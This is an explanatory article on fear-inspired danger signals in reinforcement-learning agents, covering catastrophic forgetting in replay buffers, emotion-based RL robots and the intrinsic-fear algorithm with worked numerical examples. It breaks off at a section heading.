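# Intrinsic fear and emotion-inspired danger signals in artificial agents

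## The problem a fear signal is meant to solve

A fear signal is a number, computed inside an artificial agent, that rises with predicted danger and changes what the agent learns or does. Such signals are used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The word "fear" describes the signal's function and does not imply that the agent feels anything. The signal does some of what fear does for an animal, helping to keep the agent away from harm while the harm is still avoidable.

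Designers add fear signals because an agent can learn to avoid a disaster, avoid it for a long time, and then return to it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Their method, intrinsic fear, lowers the value of states that a learned model rates as dangerous. The need for it comes from how these agents store what they learn.

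### States, actions and values

At each step, the agent observes a state, such as a car's position and speed or the pixels on a screen, and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and observes a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Its goal is to maximize its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with perfect Q-values could act optimally just by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

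Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and α the learning rate. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and each update moves the old estimate a little way towards it. Bad news travels backwards through the target. A crash lowers the Q-value of the last action before it. Once every action in some state leads to the crash, that state's low value enters the target for whatever action led there.

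In a small problem, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table with one cell for each pair of state and action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) wanted an agent that played video games from the screen image. Its input was four frames of 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which have too many possible combinations to fit in a table. They instead trained a neural network to estimate the Q-values and called it a deep Q-network, or DQN.

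A DQN agent explores by ignoring its Q-values with probability ε and acting at random, so that it finds out what other actions do. It also stores past transitions in a replay buffer, recording the state, action, reward and next state for each. The network trains on small random batches from this buffer because consecutive transitions are too similar to make good training data. Mnih and colleagues used batches of 32 and kept the one million most recent frames, overwriting the oldest as new ones arrived. One million then became the customary capacity, though *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) found that a buffer that is too large or too small can hurt learning.

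### Catastrophe states and danger states

Lipton and colleagues define a catastrophe state as one that, according to prior knowledge, a good policy should rarely or never enter. A danger state is one from which a few steps can lead to a catastrophe state. A car at the bottom of a lake is in a catastrophe state, while a car rolling down a boat ramp towards the water is in a danger state but can still brake. A car parked in the street is in neither because, as Lipton and colleagues point out, a car can't go from parked to underwater in a second. If any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state and the agent would learn nothing from the label.

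They built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show how a DQN handles such a drop. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and can move left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise. The reward at each turn equals the position. If the player falls off either end, the episode ends. The solution is to move right below a certain threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly finds a good policy and stops falling. With further training, it collapses into a policy that always moves right, and the player falls again. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

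### How success erases the disaster

On their account, the problem arises because the agent's own improvement changes its training data. A beginner crashes often, so the buffer is full of crashes. As the policy improves, the crashes stop and new safe transitions push the old ones out. Soon nothing in the data contradicts a high value for the edge of the cliff. In Adventure Seeker, nearly everything left in the buffer is consistent with the idea that further right is better.

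If a replay buffer holds one million transitions, an agent that takes one million safe steps after its last crash has no crashes left to train on. Crashes become rare in training well before that. If an early policy crashes once every 200 steps, a full buffer holds 5,000 crashes, and a random batch of 32 includes one about every six updates. If the policy improves until only ten crashes remain in the buffer, a batch contains 32 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00032 crashes on average, or one about every 3,125 updates. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) gives the age of the oldest policy in a buffer of this size as 250,000 updates, which works out to one update for every four steps. At that rate, ten crashes that entered the buffer together would be drawn about 80 times in total before they dropped out, among eight million draws.

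A bigger buffer delays this problem but doesn't solve it. An agent that kept all of a hundred million transitions, ten of them catastrophes, would never lose those ten, but it would sample one only about once every 312,500 updates. Lipton and colleagues note that under any of the usual sampling schemes, the states a policy no longer visits become a vanishingly small share of the data.

An agent that stores its Q-values in a table doesn't have this problem. Its low value for "move right at the edge" changes only when it takes that action in that state again. A neural network uses the same weights to compute the Q-values of every state, so an update that improves the estimate in the middle of the slope also shifts the estimate at the edge, and without samples from the edge nothing corrects the shift. Losing earlier learning in this way, by training on data that no longer cover it, is called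 catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" refers to the loss of learning, whether or not that loss causes harm.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tests the buffer's part in this fairly directly. The researchers trained simulated cars to park in perpendicular spaces for 500,000 steps, then switched to spaces at other angles. An algorithm that discards its samples after each round of training lost the first skill soon after the switch, while one with a million-entry buffer kept it until about step 1.25 million. A quarter of that buffer must still have come from perpendicular parking then, so performance began to slip well before the data ran out. When the researchers mixed the four kinds of parking throughout training, the agents did about as well on each kind as agents trained on it alone, which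 suggests that the networks had enough capacity for all four. However, these agents forgot because the researchers changed their task, whereas the task stays the same for an agent that has stopped crashing.

*Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment closer to that case. A controller had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, with a buffer that held only the last 50 episodes. The task stayed the same throughout. After 100 episodes the controller could swing the pendulum up in either direction, but it happened to favour one. As random exploration faded, the buffer filled with swings in that direction alone, and by episode 390 the controller could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. By episode 507 the favoured direction had flipped a few times and the controller could no longer balance the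 pendulum at all.

A buffer that kept every transition and replayed the most surprising ones largely avoided the problem on the pendulum. On a second task, positioning a steel ball with electromagnets, the same method did clearly worse than a short memory of recent episodes. De Bruin and colleagues suspect that the ball task requires very accurate values in the few states the controller visits, and that fitting all the old data as well makes those values less accurate.

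### Four causes of repeated catastrophes

Forgetting is a good explanation for why an agent returns to a disaster, but there are three other possible causes, and a fear signal addresses some of the four better than others.

The simplest reason an agent may keep making fatal mistakes is that it continues to explore at random. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so one action in ten stayed random for the rest of training. With two actions to choose from, such an agent takes the wrong one by chance about once in twenty steps. If a single wrong step is fatal, the agent will keep dying however good its Q-values are. But if disaster takes five wrong steps in a row, chance alone will produce that sequence only about once in 3.2 million attempts, so exploration is unlikely to be the cause.

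Alternatively, the reward may give too little weight to the harm, in which case the agent has forgotten nothing and is doing what its designers rewarded it for. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave. A closer shave requires more contact at a steeper angle, and the reward keeps rising until the blade cuts. Common engineering practice can make the problem worse. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training so that a single learning rate would work across games, and noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small. On that scale, one ruinous loss and two trivial wins add up to a net gain.

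Lastly, the value estimates may be wrong. An agent chooses actions by ranking their Q-values, and a small error can reverse the ranking. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes a network that rates two actions at 0 and 1 and, some updates later, at 2 and 1. If the true values are 2 and 3, the later estimates are more accurate, but the agent has switched from the second action, which is better, to the first. Errors can also be systematic. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies an overestimate in one family of goal-reaching agents when failure ends the episode, because the learning objective leaves out the future that the failure cut off.

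A designer who logs the right quantities can tell these apart.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | On a fixed set of danger states, the Q-values of the fatal actions start low and climb during a long safe stretch, before the next catastrophe |
| Random exploration | The network as it stood just before the catastrophe, run again with ε at zero, avoids it |
| Underpriced harm | The Q-values match the returns the agent really collects, and it takes the risk anyway; a larger penalty changes its choice |
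| Errors in value estimation | The Q-values of the fatal actions are too high even while the buffer holds plenty of recent catastrophes |

Forgetting and ordinary value error both leave a danger with the wrong value, but with forgetting, the network had a better value earlier. A test of whether exploration caused a disaster therefore needs the network from just before the disaster. A network saved before it forgot the danger would look safe even if forgetting was the cause.

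Forgetting alone probably does not fully explain why agents repeat catastrophes, even in Lipton and colleagues' toy problems. If missing examples were the entire problem, showing the network more catastrophes should solve it. Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophes more often and saw no improvement over the plain DQN. They took this to mean that the agent also needs to learn about the zone before the catastrophe, which is plausible. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports an agent that still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, and tentatively attributes this to forgetting. When some later episodes began from the saved starting points of failed ones, the agent moved more cautiously, but its average reward did not rise. Average reward combines the crashes avoided with the time lost to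 caution, so this result leaves the cause open and is weaker evidence against forgetting than the oversampling result.

### Predicting harm and choosing actions

Psychologists have long distinguished Pavlovian from instrumental learning. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts harm or benefit, and the prediction triggers a built-in response. A rat that has heard a tone before each of several shocks will freeze at the tone, whether or not freezing helps. In instrumental learning, the animal learns which of its actions lead to better outcomes, for instance that pressing a lever prevents the shock. Q-learning is instrumental. A plain DQN estimates the value of each action at the edge of the cliff but keeps no separate record that the edge is dangerous, so when those estimates drift, it loses the information about the danger too.

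A fear signal restores something like the Pavlovian half. It rates how dangerous a state is, and the designer decides what the rating triggers. Often the rating enters learning as an intrinsic reward, a reward or penalty that the agent computes itself and adds to the one from its environment. Moerland and colleagues use "intrinsic reward" more narrowly, for rewards such as curiosity that depend on the agent's history and not on anything particular in the world. A danger penalty only partly fits their definition, because the agent learns it from its own history but applies it to particular states.

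A separate danger predictor is usually a neural network too, and it can forget in the same way. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, met this problem when they trained a network to predict falls in a simulated four-legged robot. As the robot's gait improved, falls became rare, and a predictor trained only on incoming data would have drifted towards classifying everything as safe. They therefore stored unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, where safe ones could not displace them, and drew a fixed share of every batch from it. With that share set at half, a batch of 32 always contains 16 unsafe examples, however long ago the robot last fell.

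## Which parts of emotion have been built into agents

The fall predictor for the four-legged robot imitates a single function of fear. Since the late 1990s, other researchers have tried to give learning agents a fuller set of emotions, including joy, anger and hope. The survey by Moerland and colleagues covers 52 papers on such agents. It lists 14 that model fear, second only to joy, with 18.

The survey sorts the field by two largely independent design choices: what produces an agent's emotion and what that emotion then changes. An agent's "fear", for example, may keep it out of danger or may only change its facial expression.

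### What produces the emotion

Some agents have a simulated body with internal variables, such as energy or physical integrity. The designer sets a desired level for each, and a drive such as hunger or pain grows as the variable moves away from that level. In these agents, fear usually follows pain.

Other designers start from appraisal theory, the psychological view that an emotion results from judging what an event means for one's goals. The judgement uses general qualities such as novelty, relevance and control, which apply in any environment. Designers can turn these qualities into numbers in many ways. The survey found agents whose "control" was calculated from their model of what their actions do, the number of times they had visited a state, planning ahead, or their overall rate of success. Two agents whose fear signal rises when control is low may therefore be reacting to different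 things.

A cheaper option is to use numbers that the agent computes anyway. One is the value of a state, V(s), which is the return the agent expects from there. Another is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent expected. It is the same kind of quantity as the bracket in the Q-learning update. A negative δ means a disappointment, and an agent that can predict one has some grounds for fear.

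Finally, a designer can link the emotion directly to a sensor, for instance by making the agent afraid whenever an enemy is in view. Moerland and colleagues consider this the least useful approach because the designer must write the rule by hand for each task and learns nothing about where emotions come from.

### What the emotion changes

An emotion can add a term to the reward, so that a frightening event lowers the reward even if the environment gives no penalty for it. An emotion can also be part of the state. The agent then learns separate Q-values for when it is afraid and when it is not, which lets it react differently to the same surroundings but gives it more values to learn.

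Several designs use emotion to adjust settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate or the discount factor. Others let emotion directly influence which action the agent chooses. In the remaining agents, emotion doesn't affect learning or behaviour and only shows people what is going on inside the agent, which the survey calls an epiphenomenon. This can still be useful. Dai (2019), in *Human perception of an adaptive agent's fear*, points out that people who don't understand how a robot is learning can't give it proper feedback, and that an expressed emotion may help.

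Four sources and five effects make 20 possible pairings. The survey's tables include a fear example for 11 of them.

| Source of fear | What fear changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily need | Reward | Collisions cause pain and fear; positive emotions serve as the reward |
| Bodily need | Learning settings | The discount factor equals 1 minus fear |
| Bodily need | Expression only | A robot that people hit or pat shows fear through its gestures, voice and face |
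| Appraisal | Reward | An agent that cheats while others cooperate becomes afraid, which lowers its reward |
| Appraisal | Learning settings | Novelty combined with pain makes a robot travel more slowly |
| Appraisal | Expression only | Fear and other emotions vary with the agent's chance of reaching its goal |
| Value or prediction error | State | A very bad remembered outcome switches a robot to a separate set of Q-values |
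| Value or prediction error | Learning settings | Growing penalties cause fear, which adjusts the learning rate |
| Value or prediction error | Action choice | A separate value function, trained only on penalties, helps pick the action |
| Value or prediction error | Expression only | The agent predicts a loss and registers fear, but acts as before |
| Fixed wiring | Action choice | Seeing an enemy changes how far ahead the agent plans and which actions it considers |

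Some of these would make poor safety mechanisms. If the discount factor equals 1 minus fear, an agent with a fear of 0.1 gives a harm ten steps away 35% of its full weight (0.9 to the power of 10). When its fear rises to 0.5, that share drops to 0.1%. High fear may help this agent in an emergency, but it doesn't help the agent avoid one, because the agent almost ignores any danger more than a few steps away.

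Intrinsic fear, which lowers the learning target near danger, would sit close to the empty pairing of value and reward.

### An early emotional robot

*Emotion-triggered Learning for Autonomous Robots* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1998) describes a simulated robot that learned by reinforcement. Its internal variables included hunger, pain, temperature and restlessness, which rose when the robot made no progress. Four emotions depended on these variables. Collisions produced fear, low energy produced sadness, restlessness produced anger, and frequent movement or falling hunger produced happiness. The robot was less prone to fear when it was hungry or restless, so a hungry robot would tolerate more collisions to reach food.

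The robot's emotions supplied its reward and helped determine when it should stop what it was doing and reconsider. Gadanho and Hallam (1999) address this question of timing in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*. Each turn in a board game is an obvious time to choose and learn, but a robot receives a continuous stream of sensor readings, most of which give it no reason to change course. A sudden change in emotion can mark when the robot should choose again and learn.

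Gadanho and Hallam concluded that emotions can help a robot detect the relevant events of a learning task. According to the survey, the robot with emotions had fewer collisions and a higher average reward. But its four emotions worked together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fear.

### Fear as the worst remembered outcome

Q-learning estimates averages, which can hide a rare disaster. *Learning to avoid risky actions* (Malfaz and Salichs, 2011) gives the example of someone who likes mushrooms, is poisoned by them once, and never eats them again. An ordinary Q-learning agent would keep eating them as long as the good meals outweighed the bad one.

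Their agent keeps a second table of values alongside the usual Q-values. For each action in each state, it stores the worst result so far:

Q_worst(s, a) ← min [ Q_worst(s, a), r + γ max Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

The maximum on the right means that, after the action, the agent picks whichever next action has the least bad record. The outer minimum means that the stored value can fall but never rise. The agent then combines the two tables:

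Q_fear(s, a) = β Q(s, a) + (1 − β) Q_worst(s, a), if Q_worst(s, a) ≤ L

Q_fear(s, a) = Q(s, a), otherwise

The agent picks the action with the highest Q_fear. Outcomes below the threshold L count as bad enough to fear, and β is a "daring factor" between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at β = 0, it judges every risky action only by its worst result.

Malfaz and Salichs tested the agent in a text-based game world with food, water, medicine and an elixir. The agent had drives for hunger, thirst and weakness, and its reward was the change in its wellbeing, defined as 100 minus the sum of the three drives. Food, water and medicine each removed one drive. The elixir removed all three 95% of the time, but 5% of the time it added 4 to each, which lowered wellbeing by 12. After the agent had learned for 45,000 steps, Malfaz and Salichs froze its values and lowered β every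 5,000 steps.

| Daring factor β | Times the agent drank the elixir | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.8, the agent avoided the elixir when it was hungry but sometimes drank it when thirsty, because the values of water and elixir were then almost equal. At 0.7 and below, it never drank the elixir. The bad value had spread to the actions of walking to the elixir and picking it up, so the agent stopped pursuing it well before picking it up. Because the two tables are separate, the researchers could change the agent's caution without retraining it.

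These figures come from a single run. The researchers set L at −12, exactly the loss from a poisoning, after several experiments. A designer who didn't know the size of the worst harm beforehand would have to guess L.

It's also unclear that the cautious agent was better off. Suppose its hunger is 2, the level at which hunger begins to motivate it. Eating gains 2. Drinking the elixir gains 0.95 × (2 + x) − 0.05 × 12 on average, where x is the sum of thirst and weakness, which is more than eating gains once x exceeds about 0.74. The agent couldn't die, so the daring choice was often correct by its own reward. Malfaz and Salichs say that avoiding poison improved the agent's quality of life, but they also report that the daring agent's average wellbeing was very high. The fear mechanism makes sense mainly when the penalty is smaller than the real harm, for instance because real poisoning could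 be fatal.

The stored minimum keeps the agent from forgetting a harm, because safe steps never raise it. However, the agent must experience a harm before it can fear that harm. If each attempt carries a 5% risk, the agent has only a 40% chance of having encountered the poison after ten attempts, and a 95% chance after 60.

### The robot that feared one person

Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2013), in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, applied the same idea to Maggie, a wheeled robot that operated in their laboratory among visitors, with a music player and a charging station. Maggie had drives for energy, boredom, calm and loneliness, and its reward was again the change in its wellbeing.

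Unlike the agent in the game world, whose own action put it in danger, Maggie was in danger from people. This made it harder to work out what had caused a loss of wellbeing. If someone hits a robot while it is dancing, Q-learning may attribute the loss to the dancing. The researchers therefore gave Maggie an action called "interact", in which it did nothing while a person acted on it. Any change in wellbeing during that time had to come from the person's actions.

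Two people took turns visiting the robot. Perico always stroked or complimented it. Alvaro usually did too, but sometimes he hit or insulted it, which raised the robot's loneliness by 10. During learning, he did this in 5 of 37 interactions. This was too rare to outweigh his kind interactions on average, so the Q-value of interacting with him stayed high.

The worst remembered value, however, fell to −11.2 after another hit at step 182 of about 700. This was below the threshold of −10, so from then on Maggie treated Alvaro's presence as dangerous. Whenever he came near, a fear variable jumped from 0 to 19.9. Only the energy drive could go higher, to 20, and only when the battery was nearly flat. Because fear was now the dominant motivation, the robot used a separate set of Q-values that it learned only while afraid.

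The researchers hadn't programmed any response to fear. Maggie learned to go to the charging station or the music player, whichever it wasn't already next to. In a second experiment, the visitors followed the robot around and left when its inactivity bored them, so Maggie learned to stay still. The two responses resemble fleeing and freezing in animals, but Maggie learned both by trial and error, because each ended its encounter with Alvaro.

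To measure the benefit, Castro-González and colleagues trained the robot with and without fear and then ran each version for about 80 minutes.

| Measure | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful interactions with Alvaro | 6 of 23 | 0 of 0 |
| Average wellbeing | 87.77 | 86.72 |
| Time with wellbeing above 85 | 65% | 69.5% |
| Time with no pressing need | 72.22% | 78% |

Fear prevented every injury by ending all contact with Alvaro, even though 17 of the 23 interactions with him had gone well. That is a real drawback for a robot designed to keep people company. The robot's average wellbeing also fell slightly. The researchers explain that fear counts as one more drive in the sum used to calculate wellbeing, so a frightened robot scores lower even when nobody touches it.

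The researchers ran only one session per version, so the smaller differences in the table may well be due to chance. Alvaro's behavior also varied. He harmed the robot in 26% of their interactions in the session without fear, about twice his rate during learning. The researchers also did not compare fear with the simplest alternative, a larger penalty for each hit, which might have taught an ordinary Q-learner to avoid him.

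Maggie's fear is also permanent. If Alvaro hit the robot in its first hours and then treated it kindly for days, it would still flee from him, because later good experiences don't raise a minimum. Castro-González and colleagues compare this to post-traumatic stress and phobias in people, and wanted to make the mechanism more flexible. The fear is either on or off, so an insult from Alvaro and a serious assault would produce the same reaction if both passed the threshold.

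### Fear as anticipated loss

Joost Broekens and his colleagues approached fear from the opposite direction. They wanted to know which quantities in a reinforcement-learning agent behave like emotions, whether or not those quantities make the agent safer. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* proposes that joy and distress resemble the temporal-difference error, while hope and fear are the learned value of a state. In this model,

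fear(s) = −V(s) if V(s) is negative, and 0 otherwise.

Broekens justifies the label on the grounds that fear signals an expected loss and hope an expected gain, as V(s) does. The emotions also appear in the same order as in children. An agent must be pleased or disappointed by what happens before its state values can change, so joy and distress come before hope and fear. The survey reports that this kind of model also reproduced habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition, and extinction, in which fear fades once the harm stops.

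But a state value adds good and bad prospects together, so a likely gain can cancel out an unlikely disaster. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) avoids this by giving fear its own negative state value. It simulates agents that differ in how they perceive risk and examines how this affects the development of fear, risk-taking and gambling.

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016), in *Fear and hope emerge from anticipation in model-based reinforcement learning*, argue that hope and fear need anticipation, which requires a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. Their agent uses its model to imagine sequences of future states. Its hope comes from the best sequence and its fear from the worst. The agent can therefore fear a particular event, such as a ghost catching it in Pac-Man, whereas a state value would only indicate that the situation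 is bad.

Broekens adopted the same view in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), which defines fear as the anticipation of a negative temporal-difference error. The agent imagines a possible next state and works out how disappointed it would be to end up there. For a single step ahead, a minimal version of this definition is

fear(s) = the largest value of p(s′) × [ V(s) − r − γ V(s′) ], or 0 if none is positive

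where p(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, given both the agent's policy and the way the world responds. The bracket is −δ, the size of the disappointment. Multiplying by p(s′) makes an unlikely disaster less frightening than a likely one. A designer could leave the probability out, but then a one-in-a-million accident would cause as much fear as a near-certain one.

### Three definitions on one decision

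Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork. The long road always earns it a reward of 5. The shortcut crosses a narrow bridge, where the robot earns 10 if it gets across but loses 50 if it falls, which happens on 5% of crossings. The trip ends after either route, so there are no later rewards to discount.

The shortcut is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 on average. An ordinary Q-learner takes it, and the value of the fork is 7. If the robot has fallen before, its worst remembered outcome for the shortcut is −50. The fork's value is positive, so the robot isn't afraid under Broekens's earlier definition. When it imagines a fall, the temporal-difference error is −50 − 7 = −57, and multiplying the size of that error by the 5% risk gives a fear of 2.85.

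The table shows how the three signals respond when the robot's experience or its surroundings change. Each number is the size of the loss the signal registers.

| Situation | Worst remembered outcome | Negative state value | Anticipated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has crossed many times and fallen on 5% of crossings | 50 | 0 | 2.85 |
| It has never fallen, but its world model includes the 5% risk | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
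| A new railing prevents falls; its model includes the railing, but it hasn't crossed since | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both roads now always cost 20, and it has learned to expect this | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Only the anticipated loss warns the robot about a fall it has never experienced, and only it disappears as soon as the robot knows about the railing. Both advantages depend on the world model. If the model leaves out the risk of falling, the anticipated loss stays at zero no matter how many times the robot falls.

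In the last row, the robot is certain to lose 20 and predicts the loss correctly, yet its anticipated loss is zero because nothing will turn out worse than it expects. Most people would say that someone facing certain punishment has good reason to be afraid. A fear signal based on temporal-difference errors responds to bad surprises, so a safety designer who also cares about predictable harm would need something else to cover it.

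The same property is useful when rewards shift. Suppose the designer adds 100 to the reward for every trip. The worst remembered outcome becomes +50 and no longer counts as bad, and the state value moves even further from the level that would signal fear, but the imagined disappointment is still 57. Moerland and colleagues note in the survey that signals based on the temporal-difference error are robust to such shifts, whereas those based on the raw value are not. A designer who uses a fixed threshold, as Malfaz and Salichs did, has to reset it whenever the rewards shift.

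The definitions also lead the robot to act differently. With β at 0.9 and a threshold of −12, the shortcut's Q_fear is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.3, so the robot takes the long road. It would risk the bridge only if β were above about 0.965. The survey classes the other two signals as having no effect on behaviour, so with either of them the robot would still take the shortcut, though it might display a worried expression.

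Connecting anticipated loss to action isn't straightforward either. If the robot decides to take the long road, its probability of falling drops to zero, and so does its fear. Without fear, it again prefers the shortcut, which averages 7 to the long road's 5, and switches back. To prevent this switching, the designer would have to calculate a separate fear for each action, as if the robot were about to take it, instead of one fear for the whole situation.

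### What the survey found about benefit

Most of the surveyed papers set out to show that emotion helps an agent learn, and most report that it does. Emotional agents earned higher average rewards, learned faster, hit fewer obstacles or switched between goals more sensibly. There were exceptions, such as a hybrid of two earlier methods for tuning exploration through emotion, which did no better than the originals.

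In their survey, Moerland and colleagues conclude that emotions "may be a useful inspiration" for improving learning, a claim about as strong as the evidence supports. Nearly every team built its own test, often a small grid world, and the survey's authors found no emotional scenario that other researchers had reproduced. Many papers also omitted details needed to rebuild the agent. A designer who invents both the agent and the test can easily and unintentionally choose a world where the agent's particular emotions are useful.

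Some comparisons were also uneven. Two of the appraisal-based designs gave the emotional agent an estimate of its distance to the goal, which the ordinary agent didn't have. That estimate should help an agent learn faster whether or not it is described as an emotion.

There is less evidence on fear specifically, but it is more consistent, and most of it concerns collisions. Lee-Johnson and colleagues built a simulated robot whose fear and anger lowered its local reward. It collided less often than a robot without emotions but took longer on average to reach its destination. Its other emotions were also active, so fear may not fully explain either result.

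Williams and colleagues (2015) trained a small network to adjust the settings of a real robot's navigation system, using inputs such as pain, novelty, progress and uncertainty. After training, they examined what its two output nodes had learned. One sped the robot up in response to progress and control. The other slowed it down in response to pain and novelty, and they named it "fear". The robot had fewer collisions with this node enabled. They hadn't defined fear beforehand, so the benefit can't come from their ideas about how fear ought to work, although they did choose the inputs and the settings the network could change.

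## The intrinsic-fear algorithm and its results

Malfaz and Salichs gave their agent fear by storing the worst outcome of every action. Lipton and colleagues considered a nearly identical rule from earlier research on risk but decided against it because it changes how the agent weighs every outcome. Intrinsic fear is meant for designers who want an agent to maximize its average return almost everywhere and make an exception only for a small set of disasters.

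Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) first described the method in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on two toy problems and one Atari game. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, listed the paper under "safe exploration" among that year's workshop papers. Later versions of the paper added two more Atari games and, by 2018, theorems on how much the method reduces the agent's return.

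The method requires a catastrophe detector, which only has to recognize a catastrophe once it has happened. In a self-driving car, an impact sensor would do. The designer doesn't have to know in advance which states are dangerous or how the environment works.

The method also assumes that a good policy can stay several steps away from every catastrophe. This is reasonable for a car, which should never be a split second away from hitting a pedestrian. The assumption fails if a pot of gold lies at the edge of a cliff, because the best policy then has to go near the edge.

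### Danger states and safe states

The agent trains two neural networks, an ordinary DQN and a fear model. The fear model takes in a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A high output means that the state is likely to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The two networks have the same structure except for their output layers, although any classifier could serve as the fear model.

The fear model learns from two lists of states that the agent keeps separately from its replay buffer. When the detector registers a catastrophe, the agent adds the last k_r states of the episode to the danger list and all the earlier ones to the safe list. The number k_r is called the fear radius. If the radius is 5 and the catastrophe comes on move 80, the danger list gains 5 states and the safe list gains 75. If the episode is shorter than the radius, all its states go on the danger list.

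The algorithm never removes anything from these lists. A crash from the first hour of training is still on the danger list a million safe moves later, by which time the replay buffer would have overwritten it.

The printed algorithm differs from the text on a few details that anyone implementing the method has to settle. The algorithm's indices put k_r + 1 states on the danger list, while the text gives k_r. A more important difference is when the safe list grows. In the text, the agent adds safe states only after a catastrophe. Once catastrophes stop, both lists stop growing, and states that only a skilled agent reaches never appear on the safe list. The fear model then has to extrapolate to those states from what it learned while the agent was still unskilled.

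The algorithm in the 2018 version instead adds safe states on every step that doesn't end in catastrophe. This would include the skilled agent's experience, but each step would again add every earlier state in the episode except the most recent ones. The opening state of a 1,000-step episode would be added to the safe list almost 1,000 times. A sensible compromise is to add each state once, as soon as enough steps have passed without a catastrophe to show that it was safe.

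The danger list is also biased by old labels. Each label reflects what happened after a state under the policy the agent was following at the time, and many of those policies were bad. A state that led to a crash when the agent was a beginner stays on the list, even if a skilled agent would easily escape it. This bias at least makes the safety mechanism too cautious rather than not cautious enough.

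### What the fear model's output means

After each move, the agent updates the DQN once and the fear model once. Half of each fear-model batch comes from the danger list, labeled 1, and half from the safe list, labeled 0. This fixed share keeps the model from rating everything as safe, as it does in the four-legged robot's fall predictor.

Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states also inflates the fear model's output. Lipton and colleagues describe the output as a probability of catastrophe, but it would be one only if danger states made up half of all states. Suppose every episode lasts 200 moves and ends in a catastrophe, and the fear radius is 5. Danger states then make up 2.5% of the total, and the safe list is 39 times as long as the danger list. A kind of state that appears on the danger list once for every 39 times it appears on the safe list has a true risk of 1 in 40.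 But it is equally common in both halves of the training batch, so a well-trained fear model outputs 0.5.

A designer can convert the output back into a probability. If F is the output and π the real share of danger states, then

p = πF / [ πF + (1 − π)(1 − F) ]

With π at 2.5%, an output of 0.6 corresponds to a true risk of about 3.7%. A designer who sets the size of the penalty as if F were a real probability will therefore penalize small risks much more heavily than intended, although the inflation doesn't change which states the model ranks as more dangerous.

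### The changed target

Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from the Q-learning target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's output for the state the agent has just entered, and the fear factor λ scales the penalty.

Suppose a player on the Adventure Seeker slope receives a reward of 0.95 for a move towards the edge. The best Q-value in the next state is 50, the discount factor is 0.99, λ is 40, and the fear model outputs 0.6. An ordinary DQN has a target of 0.95 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.45. With intrinsic fear, the target is 50.45 − 40 × 0.6 = 26.45. If the network currently estimates the move's value at 49, ordinary training raises the estimate slightly, while training with intrinsic fear lowers it sharply.

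The penalty depends on the state the action leads to, so it can lower the Q-value of moving towards the edge without lowering the Q-value of moving away. The fear model affects the agent's behaviour only by changing Q-values during learning, because the agent picks actions by comparing Q-values alone. A designer who stops all learning before deployment could therefore delete the fear model without changing what the agent does.

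The replay buffer stores the environment's original reward, and the agent calculates the penalty each time it replays a transition, so the penalties on old transitions become more accurate as the fear model improves. The agent can later learn that a move was dangerous from a transition it stored before its first crash.

Lipton and colleagues include the discount factor when they introduce Q-learning but omit it from the target for intrinsic fear. In the example above, the omission changes the result only from 26.45 to 26.95, but it would matter much more over a long run. A player who stays at 0.95 forever earns 0.95 on every move, so without a discount the target would always be 0.95 higher than the value of the next state, and the estimates would rise without limit. With a discount of 0.99, they level off at 0.95 / (1 − 0.99) = 95. The omission is probably a slip, and anyone who implements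 the method should put the discount back.

### The penalty for dying and the phase-in

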